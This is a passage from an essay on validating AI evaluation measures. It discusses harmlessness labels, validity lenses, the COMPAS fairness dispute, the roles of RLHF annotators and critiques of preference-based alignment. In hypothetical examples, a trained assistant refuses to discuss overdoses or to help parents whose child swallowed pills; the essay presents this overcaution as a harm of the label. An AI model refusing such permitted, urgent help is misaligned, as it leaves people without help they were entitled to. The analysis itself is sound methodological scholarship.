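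Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers whose judgments went into them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype. If the health company had simply asked crowdworkers "Is this answer harmful?", some would have marked answers with wrong doses and others would have marked rude ones, and nobody could have said what the resulting percentage measured.

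### Disputes about the concept and about the instrument

Two critics might dispute the company's 97%. One has found that the nurses overlook wrong doses in long answers. This is a criticism of the instrument, and the company could respond by training the nurses better or giving them more time. The other points out that the assistant refuses to discuss drug overdoses, and that someone may die as a result. Better nurses would not help, because the nurses applied the company's definition of harm correctly. This critic thinks the definition is wrong, which is a disagreement about values.

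Cronbach and Meehl had noticed a similar difficulty in psychology. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and another includes hidden hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. They concluded that people who don't share a theory of the construct can't validate a test together.

When people confuse the two kinds of dispute, they can argue about values as if they were arguing about statistics. Jacobs and Wallach think this happened with COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Journalists led by Julia Angwin found that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

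Both statements can be true. Suppose two groups each have 100 defendants, and 50 people in Group 1 and 20 in Group 2 later reoffend.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk who reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend but rated high risk | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |

A high-risk rating is right 80% of the time in both groups, the kind of equality Northpointe claimed. But people in Group 1 who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be rated high risk as their counterparts in Group 2, the kind of inequality Angwin's team reported. A program like COMPAS can also make the opposite error, giving a low-risk rating to people who go on to reoffend. Several researchers have proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, such a program can't make each error equally often in both groups and also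 give high-risk ratings that are right equally often in both. More data therefore can't show whether fairness requires equal error rates or ratings that mean the same for everyone. Jacobs and Wallach argue that stating the disagreement in mathematical terms hides a moral choice from the people it affects most.

Writing the definition down separately lets more people take part in that choice. A patient who doesn't know how the nurses' ticks become a percentage can still object that the company's definition ignores refusals. Wallach and colleagues admit that the two levels affect each other in practice, because cost and feasibility often lead researchers to revise a definition. The InstructGPT team did this when it replaced "potentially harmful" with narrower questions that its contractors could answer. Such a revision may be sensible, but it changes both what the label means and how the team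 measures harm.

### Seven lenses on the harmlessness label

Jacobs and Wallach sort the evidence about a measure under seven headings, which Wallach and colleagues call lenses. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same list to examine language models used as judges. The table gives evidence that would count for and against the nurses' label.

| Lens | Evidence for the label | Evidence against it |
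|---|---|---|
| Face validity: does it look reasonable? | Doctors and patients read the definition and some labelled answers and find nothing odd. | A doctor notices that none of the three signs covers encouragement of self-harm. |
| Content validity: does the definition cover the concept, and does the instrument follow the definition? | Specialists agree that the three signs cover the main physical dangers, and an audit finds that the program counts all three. | Patients show that refusals also injure people, or the audit finds that the program ignores one of the tick boxes. |
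| Convergent validity: does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | Pharmacists who check every claim against reference books flag mostly the same answers. | The pharmacists flag mostly different answers. |
| Discriminant validity: does it differ from measures of other things? | Rude answers with sound advice still get the label "harmless". | The label follows politeness more closely than it follows danger. |
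| Predictive validity: does it predict related facts outside the definition? | Users report more injuries after answers with the label "harmful". | Users report injuries equally often after both kinds of answer. |
| Hypothesis validity: does it support what people already know about the concept? | An assistant with instructions to give reckless advice gets the label "harmful" more often than one with instructions to be careful. | The two assistants get it equally often. |
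| Consequential validity: what happens when people use it? | The company finds and corrects dangerous answers while keeping useful ones. | After training on the label, the assistant stops answering parents whose child has swallowed pills. |

These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) treats face validity only as a way to rule measures out. A measure that looks wrong probably is wrong, but a plausible one may still be mistaken, as happened when models used cost as a proxy for need.

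Agreement with another measure supports a measure's validity only to the extent that the other measure is valid. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Another program that relied on arrests would probably agree with COMPAS and share its errors. Likewise, the company would learn little from finding that its nurses agreed with a language model trained on their labels.

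The discriminant test does not require a correlation of zero. If careless answers are both ruder and more dangerous, a good measure of danger should correlate somewhat with rudeness. The company therefore has to say in advance how strong a correlation it expects, and why.

Evidence about prediction is often the most persuasive and the hardest to get. The predicted facts must lie outside the definition, so accurately predicting more of the nurses' labels doesn't count. Injuries are rare and users may not report them, so the company might have to follow a very large number of people. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) examines a measure of stereotyping in search rankings through several of the lenses, but says it can't properly discuss predictive validity without a user study.

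A bad result still doesn't show whether the definition or the labeling procedure is at fault. Wallach and colleagues suggest trying a second instrument that uses the same definition. If injury reports don't correlate with the nurses' labels but do correlate with those of pharmacists who look for the same three dangers, the problem is probably the nurses' procedure. If neither set of labels predicts injuries, the definition may be at fault.

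All these researchers treat validity as a matter of degree, so no particular number of good results makes a measure valid. Cronbach and Meehl gave an example of how one might estimate that degree. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other set can account for. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, a tentative estimate is that at least 36% of the variation does reflect creativity. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the test "validated".

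Wallach and colleagues want stronger evidence when more is at stake, and a new check whenever someone uses an instrument in a new setting. The nurses' label might be good enough for comparing two versions of the assistant but too weak to support a promise to hospitals. Michael Kane proposes setting out the whole chain of inferences from score to claim as an argument, which is one way to decide what evidence a given use needs.

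Developers may find this standard too demanding, and psychologists often fail to meet it themselves. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. This is a reason to be careful about borrowing psychologists' questionnaires, but not a reason to reject the standard.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

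Campbell and Fiske's matrix is a test of both convergent and discriminant validity. It requires measuring several attributes, which they call traits, by each of several methods. Several methods are needed because every score reflects the method as well as the trait. For example, in 1920 Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated 0.63. He thought this was far too high to be accurate and attributed it to a halo effect, in which raters who like someone rate them highly on everything.

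Suppose the company scores 500 answers in six ways. A group of crowdworkers judges whether each answer is harmless, polite and accurate, and its score for each trait is the share who say yes. Specialists then score the same three traits with checklists. Nurses look for the three dangers, linguists count courteous and rude expressions, and pharmacists check factual claims against reference books. On every measure, a higher score means a more harmless, polite or accurate answer. The correlations below are invented.

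| | Crowd: harmless | Crowd: polite | Crowd: accurate | Checklist: harmless | Checklist: polite | Checklist: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd: harmless | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Crowd: polite | 0.70 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Crowd: accurate | 0.55 | 0.50 | (0.80) | | | |
| Checklist: harmless | **0.40** | 0.20 | 0.25 | (0.90) | | |
| Checklist: polite | 0.45 | **0.72** | 0.20 | 0.25 | (0.92) | |
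| Checklist: accurate | 0.25 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.88) |

The numbers in brackets are the scores' reliabilities, which are all high. The numbers in bold measure how well the two methods agree about the same trait.

Campbell and Fiske's first check is whether the bold numbers are clearly above zero. The number for harmlessness is 0.40, which is far too large to be due to chance with 500 answers. A company that stopped here could truthfully report that its crowdworkers' label agrees with expert judgment.

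The next check compares 0.40 with the correlations between harmlessness measured by one method and a different trait measured by the other, which should be lower. But the crowd's harmlessness score correlates 0.45 with the linguists' politeness checklist, so it is slightly more closely related to polite wording than to the dangers the nurses look for.

Two methods' scores for the same trait should also correlate more strongly than one method's scores for two different traits. The crowd's scores for harmlessness and politeness correlate at 0.70, much higher than the 0.40 between methods for the same trait. This suggests that the crowdworkers form a general impression of an answer and let it influence both judgments.

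Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same way whichever method measures them, but here they don't. For the crowd, harmlessness is most closely related to politeness, while on the checklists it is most closely related to accuracy, as one would expect if factual errors make medical answers dangerous.

The crowd's politeness score does much better. It correlates with the politeness checklist at 0.72, which is higher than any other correlation involving either politeness score. On these figures, the company has a good measure of politeness and a poor measure of harmlessness, although the crowd's two scores are almost equally reliable.

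This reading assumes that the nurses' checklist captures what the company means by harm. If the company counted insults as harmful, the close relation between harmlessness and politeness would be partly correct, and the checklist would need changing. The matrix can show that two measures disagree, but people have to decide which one fits the concept.

Campbell and Fiske's examples suggest that such bad results are common. In data that Truman Kelley and A. C. Krey published in 1934, pupils' ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The association test was unreliable, which lowers all its correlations, but it still correlated slightly more with the pupils' ratings of honesty (0.14) than with their ratings of courtesy. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*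 (2024) applies Campbell and Fiske's matrix to AI, using it to assess automatic measures of how readable explanations of a model's behaviour are and how faithful they are to the model.

### Does harmlessness cause the label?

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that this whole tradition relies too much on correlations. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because heat makes the mercury expand. A barometer's reading tends to fall before it rains, but however strong the correlation, the barometer measures air pressure, not rain. They want researchers to study how an attribute produces the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

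The causal condition is hard to apply to a harmlessness label. Any injury from an answer happens after someone acts on it, so the injury can't cause the label that a nurse has already given. Something in the text, such as the dose it recommends, has to cause the label. There may also be no single attribute that a dangerous dose, an insult and a needless refusal share, in which case "harmful" is just a word that covers all three.

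One reply is that some concepts are made up of their signs and don't cause them. Wallach and colleagues allow for both kinds. Socioeconomic status, for example, consists partly of income and education, so a pay rise improves someone's status, not the reverse. If harmfulness is like this, the causal condition can still apply to each sign separately. The company could change only the dose in an answer and see whether the nurses' ticks change, then change only the tone and see whether the ticks stay the same.

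This supports a narrower claim than the company wanted to make. The experiment could show that the nurses detect dangerous doses, but not that the three dangers together make up harmfulness. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, concede that most educational tests measure a mixture of things, but don't think this justifies a looser definition of validity. By their standard, the company should say that its nurses judged 97% of the answers to be free of three particular dangers.

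Defenders of the older tradition can also reply that it already includes causal evidence. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, because a mathematics test is partly a reading test if pupils often misread the questions. They also thought experiments that try to change a score were more informative than repeating the test. The dispute is therefore more about which studies matter most than about which are allowed. Borsboom and colleagues have the better case on that point, because the experiment with doses and tone would distinguish between explanations that another correlation might not separate.

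Borsboom and Wijsen also object to Messick's inclusion of consequences. They separate three questions that they think he and later writers combined: whether a test measures what it should, how good the evidence for this is, and whether people ought to use it. In their view, a good answer to one can't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, IQ tests don't become more accurate because society benefits from them. Similarly, the nurses might detect the three dangers perfectly, but training the assistant on their labels could still be a bad idea if it then refuses to help parents in an emergency.

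In the hospital case, cost would have been a poor measure of need even if no hospital had ever used the model. The model's effect on Black patients exposed this error but was not part of it, so the case doesn't support Messick as it may seem to. It therefore seems clearer to report the accuracy of a label and the consequences of its use separately, as long as developers investigate both. Measurement still involves moral judgment. The company, for example, made a moral choice when it decided to count physical injuries and ignore refusals. Some critics charge that validation avoids the question of what is good, because it tests a measure against a definition that somebody has already chosen in this way.

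### Is harmlessness a quantity?

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell objects instead that psychologists estimate how much of an attribute there is without first showing that it is a quantity. He argues in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) that measurement requires both steps. In *Is psychometrics pathological science* (2008), he puts much of the blame on the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens's 1946 definition of measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Under this definition, a librarian who gives each book a shelf number is measuring the books. Michell's own definition, in *History and Philosophy of Measurement* (2004), requires a ratio to a unit, such as a length of three metres.

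Suppose the company gives an answer 5 harm points if it recommends a dangerous dose and 10 if it tells someone to ignore an emergency. The average score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the company announces that its assistant is half as harmful as before. That claim assumes the second kind of answer is exactly twice as bad as the first, but somebody simply chose the numbers 5 and 10.

The theory of trade-offs that Luce and Tukey published in 1964 sets several requirements, known as cancellation conditions, for testing whether an attribute is a quantity. Suppose the harm of an accident depends on how bad each injury is and how many people suffer it. The simplest condition is that the order of the injuries must stay the same whatever the number of people. Someone who judges one burn worse than one bruise must also judge a hundred burns worse than a hundred bruises. Further conditions concern combinations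 of changes in both factors. Michell claims that nobody has yet produced psychological data that satisfy more than the simplest condition, and he concludes that nobody has shown any psychological attribute to be a quantity.

*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* replies that any proposed measure would fail an exact test of these conditions, given enough data, because no behaviour depends on one trait alone. Some psychometricians, the specialists in psychological testing, add that scientists can never test a hypothesis in isolation, and that their statistical models do test the assumption that a trait is a quantity, together with other assumptions. These replies show that failing an exact test doesn't prove that harmfulness isn't a quantity. But showing that it is one would still require evidence that the conditions hold at least approximately, and the company has never looked for any.

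Many claims about values don't need a quantity, though. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for attributes that a person either has or lacks, such as amnesia, and the nurses' label sorts answers into two classes in the same way. If the old version of the assistant gave 60 harmful answers out of 2,000 and the new version gives 30, the company can say that the new version gives half as many harmful answers, since that only requires counting, but not that it is half as harmful, because the remaining 30 may be the ones most likely to kill somebody.

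## The view that the annotators' role decides what their labels show

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that annotators may be standing in for a system's designers, giving evidence, or making decisions on the public's behalf. The same label supports a different conclusion in each case. Testing a label the way psychologists test a questionnaire assumes that the label is used to measure something, which isn't true of every role.

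Suppose a user asks an assistant for the lyrics of a song that contains a racial slur, and the assistant prints them in full. Ten annotators judge whether the answer is offensive, and seven say it is.

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators try to answer as the designers would if they had time to read every case. If the designers read the lyrics and find them inoffensive, the seven annotators are mistaken, and the designers have no reason to defer to them.

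If the annotators are giving evidence, the designers would be irrational to ignore it. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community thinks. In the second case, if seven out of ten annotators label a song's lyrics offensive, that is a rough estimate of the share of people who would find them offensive, and the designers' own opinion of the lyrics doesn't affect it.

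If the annotators have authority, the seven have outvoted the three, and the assistant should stop printing such lyrics. Even designers who still see nothing wrong with the lyrics have a reason to comply, much as citizens have a reason to obey a law they would have voted against. Coyne distinguishes this authority, which depends on who the annotators are, from evidence, which depends on what they say. Authority gives the designers a reason to act directly, whereas evidence gives them a reason to believe something, from which they work out what to do.

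Only annotators who give evidence measure something independent of the project. Annotators who act as an extension of the designers cheaply reproduce judgments that the designers could have made themselves. Annotators with authority settle by vote what the assistant should do, without claiming to have found the correct answer. Their vote should be judged by whether it was legitimate, meaning that they had the right to decide and did so by a fair procedure.

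### How the role changes the work

Coyne argues that developers need to know the annotators' role before they can decide whom to hire, what to ask, and how to check and combine the answers.

| Role | Whom to choose | A question that suits the role | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict per answer |
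| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this answer true? | By agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict per answer |
| Evidence about community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement, and not against the designers' labels | The share of people who say yes |
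| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement, and not against the designers' labels | By a rule that people can defend as fair, such as majority vote |

A bare question such as "Is this output offensive?" doesn't tell annotators which role they have, because it fits every role. The wording also has to suit the people who answer. Asking what most people think makes sense for someone who knows a community well. Members of a representative sample should be asked for their own opinions instead. If 60% of a community objects to the lyrics and everybody knows it, everyone in the sample will say that most people object, and the answers won't show that 40% don't.

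Whether and why annotators should be diverse also depends on their role. Designers who want copies of their own judgments have no reason to seek diversity and would expect to end up with annotators who resemble them. Estimating public opinion requires annotators from each group in proportion to its size. Finding out what injures people requires annotators with a wide range of experience, whatever the proportions. Someone who has left a violent partner may notice that advice is dangerous when a hundred other annotators don't. If annotators have the authority to decide, proportional representation is a matter of fairness, and small minorities may need more influence than their numbers give them.

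Agreement between annotators is a sensible check when they are all trying to find the same answer. If pharmacists disagree about whether a dose is safe, some of them must be wrong. But when the labels are meant to measure public opinion, disagreement can be the finding. If 60% of a community would call a song's lyrics offensive and 40% would not, two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected if they each tossed a coin. A developer who dropped dissenters until agreement reached 90% would be left with a group split about 95 to 5, and would have lost the information it hired the annotators to provide. Disagreement is also no sign of error when annotators have the authority to decide a question, just as a 60 to 40 vote in a parliament is a normal result.

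Even when annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgments, agreement between annotators is only an indirect check. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors partly for agreement with its researchers, yet the contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, less often than a separate group that had taken no screening test (77%). Annotators can therefore agree with one another without having been chosen for agreeing with the designers. Comparing their labels with the designers' own is a more direct check, but when annotators are meant to give evidence, it helps only if the designers' labels are accurate.

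The target also determines how labels should be combined. If three annotators judge a fact independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority verdict will be correct about 78% of the time, which is a reason to keep only that verdict. If the target is public opinion, keeping only the majority verdict would make a 60–40 split look unanimous.

### What real projects asked of their annotators

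Developers rarely say which role they have in mind for annotators, so Coyne infers it from how they describe and design their projects. He reads InstructGPT as a case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues said that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions, answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room, and preferred candidates who matched their own judgments at least 75% of the time.

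But that sentence comes second in a list of caveats, between one about the contractors' preferences and one about what OpenAI's customers find valuable. Coyne's account also allows for the instruction to work out what each user wanted, because designers can want their system to follow other people's wishes. They should then choose annotators who understand those people, and it matters less whether the annotators agree with the designers. InstructGPT is best read as extension of this kind, so its labels are evidence about users only as far as the contractors and researchers understood those users.

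Anthropic took a looser approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose the more helpful of two replies or, in a separate task, the more harmful. The researchers mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" "as they see fit". They selected workers for the quality and variety of their writing, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. When they later compared their own choices with the workers', the two matched only about 63% of the time, against 50% expected by chance.

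That would be a poor result for extension, and Coyne classes the project as evidence. But this reading fits badly with the researchers' stated purpose. They said they wanted to test a training technique, not to define helpfulness or harmlessness, and that they had avoided the question of how assistants ought to behave. To test the technique, they needed preferences that a model could learn, even if those preferences were not good evidence about harm.

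Bai and colleagues also guided the workers more than "as they see fit" suggests. In their instructions, they judged sample replies and condemned one for making up the price of a flight. They discussed difficult cases with their regular workers over Slack. They also tested the reward model on comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had prepared, and took its 86% accuracy as confirmation that it had learned "the desired lessons" from the workers' data. This test checks the model against the designers' labels, as one would for extension.

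The same project shows a practical problem with using agreement as a check. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, those who had raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because the better reply was harder to identify. Selecting workers by their agreement scores would have favoured those who asked easy questions.

Some classifications depend on which feature of a project one emphasises. In 2022, Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked annotators whether answers broke rules such as one against giving financial advice. Coyne classifies these labels as evidence, since whether an answer gives financial advice looks like a matter of fact. But the rules were the developers' policy, and Coyne's example of extension is a question about company policy.

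His main example of authority is jury learning, a method that Gordon, Patel and colleagues developed in *Jury Learning* (2022) for cases where annotators disagree. The person building a classifier decides how many jury seats go to annotators with particular characteristics. They might give half the seats to women when the comment is about women. A model trained on past labels predicts how each annotator would judge a new comment. The system then repeatedly draws juries with that makeup, averages the predicted judgments within each jury, and outputs the median of those averages.

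Gordon and colleagues justify jury learning by arguing that no classifier can satisfy every user, so somebody has to choose whose view prevails. Coyne notes that this is an argument about who should decide. But the person who allocates the jury seats makes that choice. The jurors never see the new comment being classified, can't discuss it, and may not know that they are on a jury. Jury learning requires a developer to state whose opinions count, which is useful, but it doesn't give those people any power.

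*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives the public a larger role. The team asked members of the public for guidelines on how an AI system should behave and had them vote on these. According to *C3AI* (2025), the team then selected guidelines by vote, grouped them, rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. Coyne thinks this probably mixes authority with evidence. The public chooses the principles, and the model extends the public's judgment instead of the designers' when it applies them.

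The researchers kept some control because they ran the consultation and rewrote the chosen statements as principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the project as a step towards democratic alignment but notes that it is a form of majority rule. The project's legitimacy therefore depends on whether the rewritten principles still mean what people voted for, and on whether a majority should prevail on that subject.

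### Three faults that come from mixing roles

Coyne uses the term "self-defeat" for cases where parts of a project work against each other. For example, a developer might recruit annotators to represent community standards and then remove those who disagree with the designers. He sees a mild case in Anthropic's Slack channel, where the researchers' views could dilute the independent judgment they had hired the workers for. He accepts, however, that the channel may have been necessary.

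His other example is less convincing. He thinks OpenAI departed from extension when it tested candidates on recognising sensitive speech and asked which cultural groups' sensitivities they could judge. But Ouyang and colleagues had labelled the test items themselves and scored candidates by agreement with those labels, as extension requires. Only the question about cultural groups concerned knowledge that the researchers might lack, and even that fits extension if they wanted a system that avoids offending those groups.

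Fragmentation happens when instructions leave the role open and annotators fill it in differently. If four of the ten annotators judge the song lyrics by company policy, three by their own feelings and three by what they think the public would say, the 70% who call them offensive aren't a sample of any one kind of judgment. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT's instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose standard to use. But the full instructions defined all three words, with examples, and explained how to trade them off. For borderline cases, however, they told contractors to ask which output they themselves would rather receive from a customer assistant, and elsewhere to use their best judgment. Some fragmentation therefore seems likely, but showing it would require asking contractors how they had understood the task. Coyne calls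 for interviews with annotators, and for experiments on how much instructions change their answers.

The most serious fault is misattribution, in which a developer publicly describes the annotators as having one role but gives them another. A company might announce that a panel of citizens set its assistant's limits, even though its staff had dismissed panellists who disagreed with the staff. If the assistant then harmed somebody, the company could blame the panel for the company's own decision. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term other philosophers use for hiding one's responsibility behind a technology. Outsiders would find misattribution hard to detect because, according to Lambert, the collection of preference data is one of the most opaque parts of RLHF.

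### Can annotators decide for the public?

Paid annotators have no obvious right to decide how everyone's AI assistant behaves. Coyne agrees that a single annotator has no such right, but he argues that a group can acquire authority if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers consent to follow its decisions. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature". The sampling condition draws on philosophers who would choose legislators by lottery instead of election.

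The workforces in these projects did not meet the first condition. Three quarters of the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey were under 35. Of the 28 regular Anthropic workers who answered a survey, none was over 54 and only one was Black. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were also each decided by one person rather than a group.

Annotators' dependence on the company matters more than the fact that it pays them. Legislators are also paid, but the government can't dismiss them for how they vote, whereas a company can stop hiring an annotator. Coyne replies that organisations can create independent bodies, as governments do with some agencies. The designers would still choose which values to ask about and how to count the answers, but they would not change the results. This could work if the developer stopped correcting annotators' opinions and removing people for holding them.

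A further objection is that someone who says which answer is more harmful is giving an opinion, not making a decision. Coyne replies that many cases are so hard, and many questions so open, that answering amounts to deciding, particularly when annotators are asked only which answer they prefer. That conclusion seems hasty, because a person who likes jokes in answers about their own health hasn't decided that everyone should get them. Annotators can hardly exercise authority without knowing that they have it, so the question has to specify what their answer will be used for.

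The designers' consent also gives users less reason to accept the panel's decisions than it may appear to. Coyne defines authority modestly, as the ability to give others somewhat binding reasons to act that don't depend on whether the one giving them is right. A company that promises to follow a panel has such a reason. But a user whom the assistant refuses to help made no promise, and, as Coyne acknowledges, nobody elected the panel. The user's only reason to accept the result is that the panel was a fair sample of people like them. That is a better reason than the preferences of a few designers, but much weaker than the claim of an elected parliament, which the user could help to vote out.

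### Can a fair procedure replace accuracy?

A fair vote can settle what an assistant should do, but not what is true. If a representative panel voted 60 to 40 that adults can safely take 10 grams of paracetamol a day, the dose would still be dangerous. A fair vote could settle whether an assistant should discuss overdoses at all, because reasonable people disagree about that even when they know the facts, and somebody has to decide.

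Coyne applies this to whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but he thinks the choice of whether to state it calls for democratic input. A drawback of putting procedure first is that if a panel voted against answering, the assistant would withhold a well-established fact from users who asked for it.

He does limit annotators' discretion, since a decision about what is harmful must still express a reasonable view of harm. But somebody has to enforce that limit, and if the designers do, they can overrule the panel whenever they find it unreasonable. Another approach requires both fairness and accuracy. The philosopher David Estlund compares political representatives to juries, whose verdicts deserve respect both because the jurors are chosen at random and because they tend to get things right.

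A company that followed a fair procedure could truthfully say that a representative panel had decided how its assistant should behave, but that wouldn't show that the behaviour is good for users. The vote might be evidence of what the public wants, since the panel is a sample of the public, but only if the members voted for what they wanted and not for a compromise they could accept. To support its claim about the procedure, the company would have to show that the panel was representative, that its members understood the question, and that the trained assistant does what they decided. On the last point, according to *C3AI*, nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained on a constitution follow any specific principle in it.

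### A different role for each question

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions, each with its own annotators, instructions and checks. Whether a medicine dose is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so developers should seek evidence from people who know. Whether repeating a slur from a song is offensive depends, in his view, on community standards, so developers should estimate public opinion. For political controversies, he would give authority to a representative group. He would mostly leave tone to the designers, because a company has some right to decide how its own product talks, and nobody else has much standing to object.

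Extension also has the advantage of leaving the developer clearly responsible for the result. A company that defers to experts or a panel can say it had good reason not to interfere, and it may then be unclear who answers for any harm. But extension lets a few designers make decisions that affect many people.

The choice of role for annotators often depends on a prior ethical question. Someone who thinks that slurs wrong the people they target, whatever the majority believes, will reject using public opinion to decide what is offensive. "Harmless" covers several such questions, so a single label for it will usually mix roles. Splitting it into separate labels makes the disagreements easier to see, but the designers still choose the annotators' role for each label unless they delegate that choice too.

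Developers who ask separate questions also need to decide how to weigh the answers when they conflict. Bai and colleagues had already collected labels for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. By changing the balance between the two, they could produce assistants that avoided almost every sensitive subject or assistants that almost always engaged. Coyne replies that any method that produces a single score has to weigh values somehow, and that developers can also ask whether designers, evidence or a representative body should determine the weights. If the designers set them, the assistant's behaviour in a conflict reflects the designers' judgment, even if the public supplied every label.

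## The view that preferences are not values

Some critics would deny that researchers had measured anyone's values even if the researchers chose suitable annotators, asked them a clear question and recorded their preferences without error. These critics point out that people rank one option above another for many reasons, only some of which are values.

Suppose an AI companion app asks four people at midnight whether they want to carry on chatting or stop, and all four carry on. Ana does so out of habit. Ben has been trying for weeks to cut down and can't. Chloe wants to go to bed but feels it would be rude to leave. Dev is working out how to give his sister the proper apology he believes he owes her. The company records the same preference for each of them. Dev's choice expresses something he values, and Chloe's may too, if she thinks she owes courtesy to a program. Ben's choice goes against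 what he values. If the company trains the companion on these records, it will get better at keeping all four talking, even though Ben is trying to cut down.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that revealed preferences, which are rankings inferred from behaviour, mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads. For example, if someone puts work before relationships, the inferred ranking is the same whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure from others.

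### Thick concepts

Philosophers call concepts such as "cruel" and "respectful" thick because they both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a joke cruel is saying that it hurts somebody for fun and that this counts against it. "Better" is a thin concept because it evaluates a thing without describing it. A preference is just as thin, since it leaves out the reason for the ranking.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, including thick judgments. Predicting how a preference will extend to new cases therefore requires knowing the reasons behind it. Suppose two annotators both reject a long, cruel joke in favour of a short, kind one. Maya rejects it because it is cruel, and Tom because it is long. If the next pair is a short, cruel joke and a long, kind one, Maya will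 pick the kind one and Tom the short one.

A developer could try to separate cruelty from length by collecting enough varied pairs, so that a reward model learns how much each one matters. This works for length, which a program can count, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that it works as well for evaluative concepts, because applying them takes several steps of reasoning. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. Even a model with the right weights would not represent how people justify the trade-offs they make.

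Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose describing a decision in three stages. A person first judges the options by each concept that seems relevant, then weighs these judgments against one another as far as possible, and finally acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps. Preference data records only the final choice. They admit that choices alone may not be enough to reconstruct the earlier stages, and suggest that language models could help because they seem to learn roughly how people use evaluative words. They offer this as a proposal for research and report no test of it.

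Reasons also affect what can be done about a disagreement. Edelman and colleagues describe one group that ranks free speech above content moderation and another that does the reverse. The first group may think that open debate helps people find the truth, and the second that abusive speech violates people's dignity. The groups can argue about these reasons and may find a rule that both accept, whereas the rankings alone look like a difference in taste.

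### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe what they call the preferentist approach to alignment as a cluster of four assumptions. They say most approaches to alignment rely on at least two of them.

One assumption is that people act, more or less, to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and that a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, can represent those preferences. Most models allow for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones, such as misjudging small probabilities, and these don't average out over more choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour can't even rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. Someone who keeps eating chocolate may love it and choose well, or hate it and choose badly every time. Favouring the simpler explanation doesn't show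 which is true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead assume that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, and would give more weight to choices made after longer thought.

Another assumption is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard. This requires complete preferences. The usual argument for completeness is that others can exploit an agent whose preferences have gaps. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B, then B for the worse version of A, and end up worse off. But the agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, so gaps need not be irrational. Expected utility theory also provides no test of whether preferences are acceptable, since a person who consistently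 enjoys hurting others can satisfy every axiom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend work on systems that can reason about which preferences people ought to have.

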